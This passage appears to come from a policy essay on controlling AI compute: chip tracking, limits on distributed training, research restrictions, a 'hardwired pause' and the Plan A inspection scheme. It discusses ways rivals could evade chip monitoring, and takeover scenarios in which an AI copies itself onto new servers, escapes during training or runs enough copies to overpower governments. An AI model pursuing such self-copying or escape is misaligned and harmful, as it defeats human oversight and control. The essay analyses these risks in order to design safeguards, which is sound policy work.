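Governments could then inspect smaller clusters too. An ordinary AI server holds eight H100s, so a limit much below sixteen would affect laboratories and firms that own a single machine. Barnett accepts that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

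Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical methods of monitoring and control and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records and power meters are already useful. Software that examines power use and network activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise what they are running.

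A tamper-resistant circuit that counts each chip's operations could provide stronger evidence. One design would take up less than 1% of an H100, so the main obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop the circuit, and another 4 years before enough chips have it. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and that requirement falls by 3× a year, the requirement will drop below MIRI's limit in about four years, before enough chips have the circuit.

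### Distributed training and memory limits

Training usually needs a large cluster partly because the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, several sites train separate copies of the model and combine their results only occasionally. Far less data passes between the sites, so they can be far apart. The total number of FLOP doesn't fall, but no single site has to be large, so it is harder to infer the size of a training run from the size of one cluster.

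According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips. But 0.1% of Grok 4's training is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what MIRI would allow anyone to use. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods.

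He first suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, citing a 2026 analysis by Rahman at MIRI. Each site has to hold the model it is training, so less memory means a smaller model or more sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that the 1,280 GB limit in MIRI's treaty would raise the cost of an illegal 10²⁵ FLOP training run by roughly half. That increase would hardly deter a state, since the computation for such a run costs only about $19 million at the October 2026 rental price.

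Honest users would lose little, because they could register projects that exceed the memory limit. The limit stops working when a dangerous model is small enough to train within it. It also does little to stop people from running existing models, because the 1 TB of weights in a leading open model would fit on a permitted cluster.

Barnett mentions stronger measures, such as asking internet providers to look for data traffic typical of distributed training, or giving the job to intelligence agencies. The first would mean monitoring networks that everybody uses, and he doubts it would work against a competent opponent.

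### Restricting research

Restrictions on research are meant to stop the requirement from falling. Barnett thinks governments would need some if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would aim them at work that makes AI more capable in general or improves distributed training, and leave safe, narrow applications alone.

Inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can now advance the most capable AI, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that won't cooperate, and states may refuse to open military laboratories to foreign inspectors. Interviews would also be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

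Secrecy restricts scientific freedom and also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the danger. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that companies publish more of their research so that outside experts can follow the progress of automated AI research and governments can respond better. But publishing more would also help people with small clusters build powerful AI. Companies might reduce this conflict by reporting what their models can do while keeping the training methods secret.

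Research restrictions can delay any of the stages in the table but can't reverse them. They are weakest against an idea that someone can work out alone and test on one chip.

### Whether fewer chips would mean fewer discoveries

Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so limiting chips might slow the discovery of better algorithms without any ban on research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 past inventions. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used them in pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from text. For each invention, he went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated two quantities:

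- the total FLOP in the paper's experiments
- the combined speed of the hardware

He then counted how many inventions would have stayed within various caps on total FLOP, including the training compute of GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and on speed, including different numbers of H100s. Limiting researchers to the FLOP used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the inventions, and so would limiting them to eight H100s.

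The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single RTX 4090 could perform in two weeks. Nine of the inventions needed hardly any FLOP. Some of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. A few of the inventions that needed little computation still required a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

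Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow progress dramatically. He also thinks export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research. But the computation used to develop an invention has grown about 2.5× a year, excluding the nine inventions that needed hardly any. If this continues, the median invention of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might slow progress.

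The study leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so the true amounts were higher. Researchers under a cap would also use their computation more carefully and might concentrate on methods that suit small machines, so a strict cap could encourage research that makes small clusters dangerous.

A bigger weakness is that the study counts every invention equally, so half the inventions might have produced much more or much less than half the progress. The Transformer alone accounts for a large share of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and its experiments fit easily within both caps that ruled out half the list. On this evidence, chip limits would do more to stop people using an efficient method at large scale than to stop them discovering it.

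### When a dangerous model already exists

Barnett sees two ways to control the use of a dangerous model after someone has trained it. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as bioweapon design or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to cover even the small clusters that can run the model. He thinks it would cost far less to prevent the training.

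If the developer were ordered to delete the model, nobody could prove that every copy was gone, because frontier training puts copies of the weights on many chips and developers save intermediate versions. An AI that could find new servers and copy itself would be even harder to remove. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he warns that even this might not be enough.

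Governments may need to monitor inference even before anyone trains such a model, because longer reasoning can partly replace training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that models below the EU's training-compute threshold can reach frontier-level performance through reasoning and repeated attempts.

How much an inspection intrudes on privacy depends on the method. An inspector can check which model a data centre is running without reading anyone's conversations, but looking for forbidden work probably requires examining some of what users ask.

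Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes that governments limit training computation, restrict what people can ask models to do and at what scale, and check who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It argues that opponents will eventually get round any single control, but that defeating all three takes much more effort. This is a good argument for combining controls against a rival that depends on rented computation, but it doesn't apply to somebody who has the weights and owns enough chips to run them.

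### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a plan for a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explains that these chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. They could also block any model that hadn't passed safety standards.

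Some versions would build one model's structure and weights into the circuits. According to a Mint article by three of the authors, such chips already exist but aren't very attractive commercially because new models replace old ones quickly. A pause would remove that drawback.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to stop for about ten years if each can verify what the other is doing. Owners would gradually retire their existing chips, and until then inspectors would have to register them and check that nobody used them for forbidden training. Fithian expects most of the chips to be easy to find, because companies record purchases of such expensive equipment and deduct the cost from their taxes. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, says the group's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing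 chips.

Even 0.1% of 31 million H100-equivalents is 31,000, which could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, nearly as much as Grok 4's training used. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and there might be fewer than 31,000, since Krueger says "more than". But if a dangerous model needed only 10²⁴ FLOP, a few hundred of these chips could train it within a few months.

The proposed pause is aimed at much larger training runs. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and he thinks work on that scale would be very hard to disguise. The Mint article concedes that inspectors may be unable to detect someone training a small model on a single computer, and says that how long the pause could last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

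If efficiency improved 3× a year for ten years, a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve as much as 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP does today, which is more than Grok 4's training used. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have few large machines for testing new methods. Hidden chips would also wear out, and secret replacements would be hard to make. Neither effect helps much against an algorithm that already works on gaming cards, unless the pause covers those cards too.

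The plan's greatest advantage over an ordinary training limit comes after somebody has created or stolen a dangerous model. Chips that run only approved models can't run it, so it could spread only to older or illegal hardware. If Byrnes is right that a real AGI must keep learning while it works, inference-only chips might not be able to run one properly.

These benefits arrive slowly, as the new chips replace the old, and the plan has other drawbacks. The Mint article warns that developers of approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulate them. Scientists who need to train models would have to use internationally supervised centres. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be getting governments to agree.

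### Registration and inspection in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends another approach, called Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

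Astral Codex Ten lists the main chip rules:

- Chip factories, buyers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs, and can prove what code they are running.
- Software in the chips eventually lets either country halt them at any time.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short news summary, says the plan aims to track 98.5% of chips and assumes that untrackable computation won't become feasible for ten years. Based on the number of chips in mid-2026, the other 1.5% would be about 465,000 H100-equivalents. The plan therefore works only if a dangerous run needs more chips than that, or if the untracked chips are too scattered to use together.

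Plan A largely leaves today's consumer hardware alone because it estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many for anyone to recruit secretly. If production were heading for about twice its current level, governments could limit it with tradable permits or redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. This approach works while the requirement stays close to that of a frontier model. If the requirement fell a thousandfold, 0.005–0.01% of the world's devices would be enough. If one gaming card were enough, the total number of devices would not matter.

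Critics have called the scheme Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten replies that the government already regulates drugs such as Xanax in much the same way, through registered factories and pharmacies, inspections and sales records. It estimates that the chip industry is now more heavily regulated than about half of American industries, and that Plan A would raise that share to about 95% and might raise chip prices by a few per cent. It adds that the US government introduced some similar rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers and independent tests of chip performance.

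The comparison is fair for $40,000 chips in data centres but not for gaming cards, because tracking what private owners do at home is very different from inspecting a factory. Another drawback of the plan, unrelated to surveillance, is that the two countries would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Companies would instead have to publish their training research, so that many firms in several countries could build comparable AI. This would spread power more widely, but it would also give every efficiency improvement to anyone with unregistered chips.

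*Agreements Have a Clock* argues that such an agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. As the requirement falls, a secret project needs fewer chips and can finish sooner, so inspections that were frequent enough in 2029 may be too infrequent by 2035.

### Whether partial control is worth having

Byrnes thinks chip controls would help only marginally if a new paradigm is as cheap as he expects. Tens of thousands of groups could then train the AI without the data centres that inspectors watch. Defenders of chip controls have three replies.

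The first argument for chip controls is that they give governments more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, have independent auditors check this, and move most of their computation away from research on more capable models. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of computation from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think this is enough to prevent a takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place. The delay would also give people more time to find Byrnes's algorithm, so it helps only if governments use the time.

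A stronger reply is that chip controls cover the approach now closest to dangerous capability. Language models already do hours of skilled work, while nobody has demonstrated a brain-like algorithm that learns a broad range of skills. Someone who thinks such an algorithm has a 50% chance of arriving first still has reason to worry about language models. Byrnes has less reason to accept this argument, since he doubts that language models will ever become superintelligent, but a government shouldn't rely on that view.

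Chip controls could also limit how many copies of an AI can run. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per human-equivalent, sixteen H100s can run at most 160 human-equivalents, and 10 million would need a million H100s. Even an AI trained on a gaming card might therefore need large data centres before it could overpower governments. Data-centre operators would have to check what their customers run to keep it out, so this argument supports inference monitoring more than limits on training. The argument is weaker for a superintelligence, which might not need many copies, and for an AI that can spread across millions of gaming computers.

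Critics answer that the drawbacks are certain but the benefits aren't. Inspectors may want to enter military sites, and a government that can switch off chips or decide which models may run could abuse that power. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but he doubts leaders would accept similar inspections for AI today. Fist and colleagues aren't sure the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the harm, partly because governments might do it badly.

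The critics' case gets stronger as the requirement falls. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres affects few people directly and covers most of the world's AI chips. Inspecting every small cluster would be far more intrusive and would still miss some, and extending inspections to homes would take away an enormous amount of freedom for very uncertain protection. Byrnes's objection is therefore a good reason to exempt homes from inspection, but a poor reason to exempt large data centres.

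### Policies that don't depend on hardware

Governments can also regulate developers directly. Barnett suggests mandatory reports on AI capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, and inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, as at American nuclear plants. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the pause would be to require companies to use all their computation to run models.

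Fist and colleagues look for policies that would be worthwhile even if the worst risks never appeared. Besides transparency, they recommend building up governments' technical expertise, developing ways to verify agreements, and improving society's ability to withstand and recover from disruption by AI. How well such measures would work against a cheap paradigm depends on who discovers it:

| Policy | A large AI company finds it | An unknown small group finds it |
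|---|---|---|
| Reports and resident inspectors | Inspectors may see the research early | No inspectors are present |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can warn the government | Members can too, if they recognise the danger |
| Capability tests | Work if the law covers models of every size | Work only if the group submits its model |
| A pause on named companies | Can stop further development | Has no effect |
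| Stronger defences | Make an attack harder | Make an attack harder |

Rules for developers should therefore apply to any company doing advanced AI research, however little computation its latest model used. If capability tests were required only above a FLOP threshold, they would miss the low-compute models that most need testing. Even without a threshold, a test might come too late if an AI can escape during training.

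Stronger defences are the only policy in the table that doesn't require finding the developer. Fixing security holes, protecting power grids and preparing for epidemics would make several kinds of attack harder, whatever hardware the attacker used. These defences would be most useful against a human-level AI running only a few copies. They might only delay a superintelligence, and nobody can test them against one in advance.
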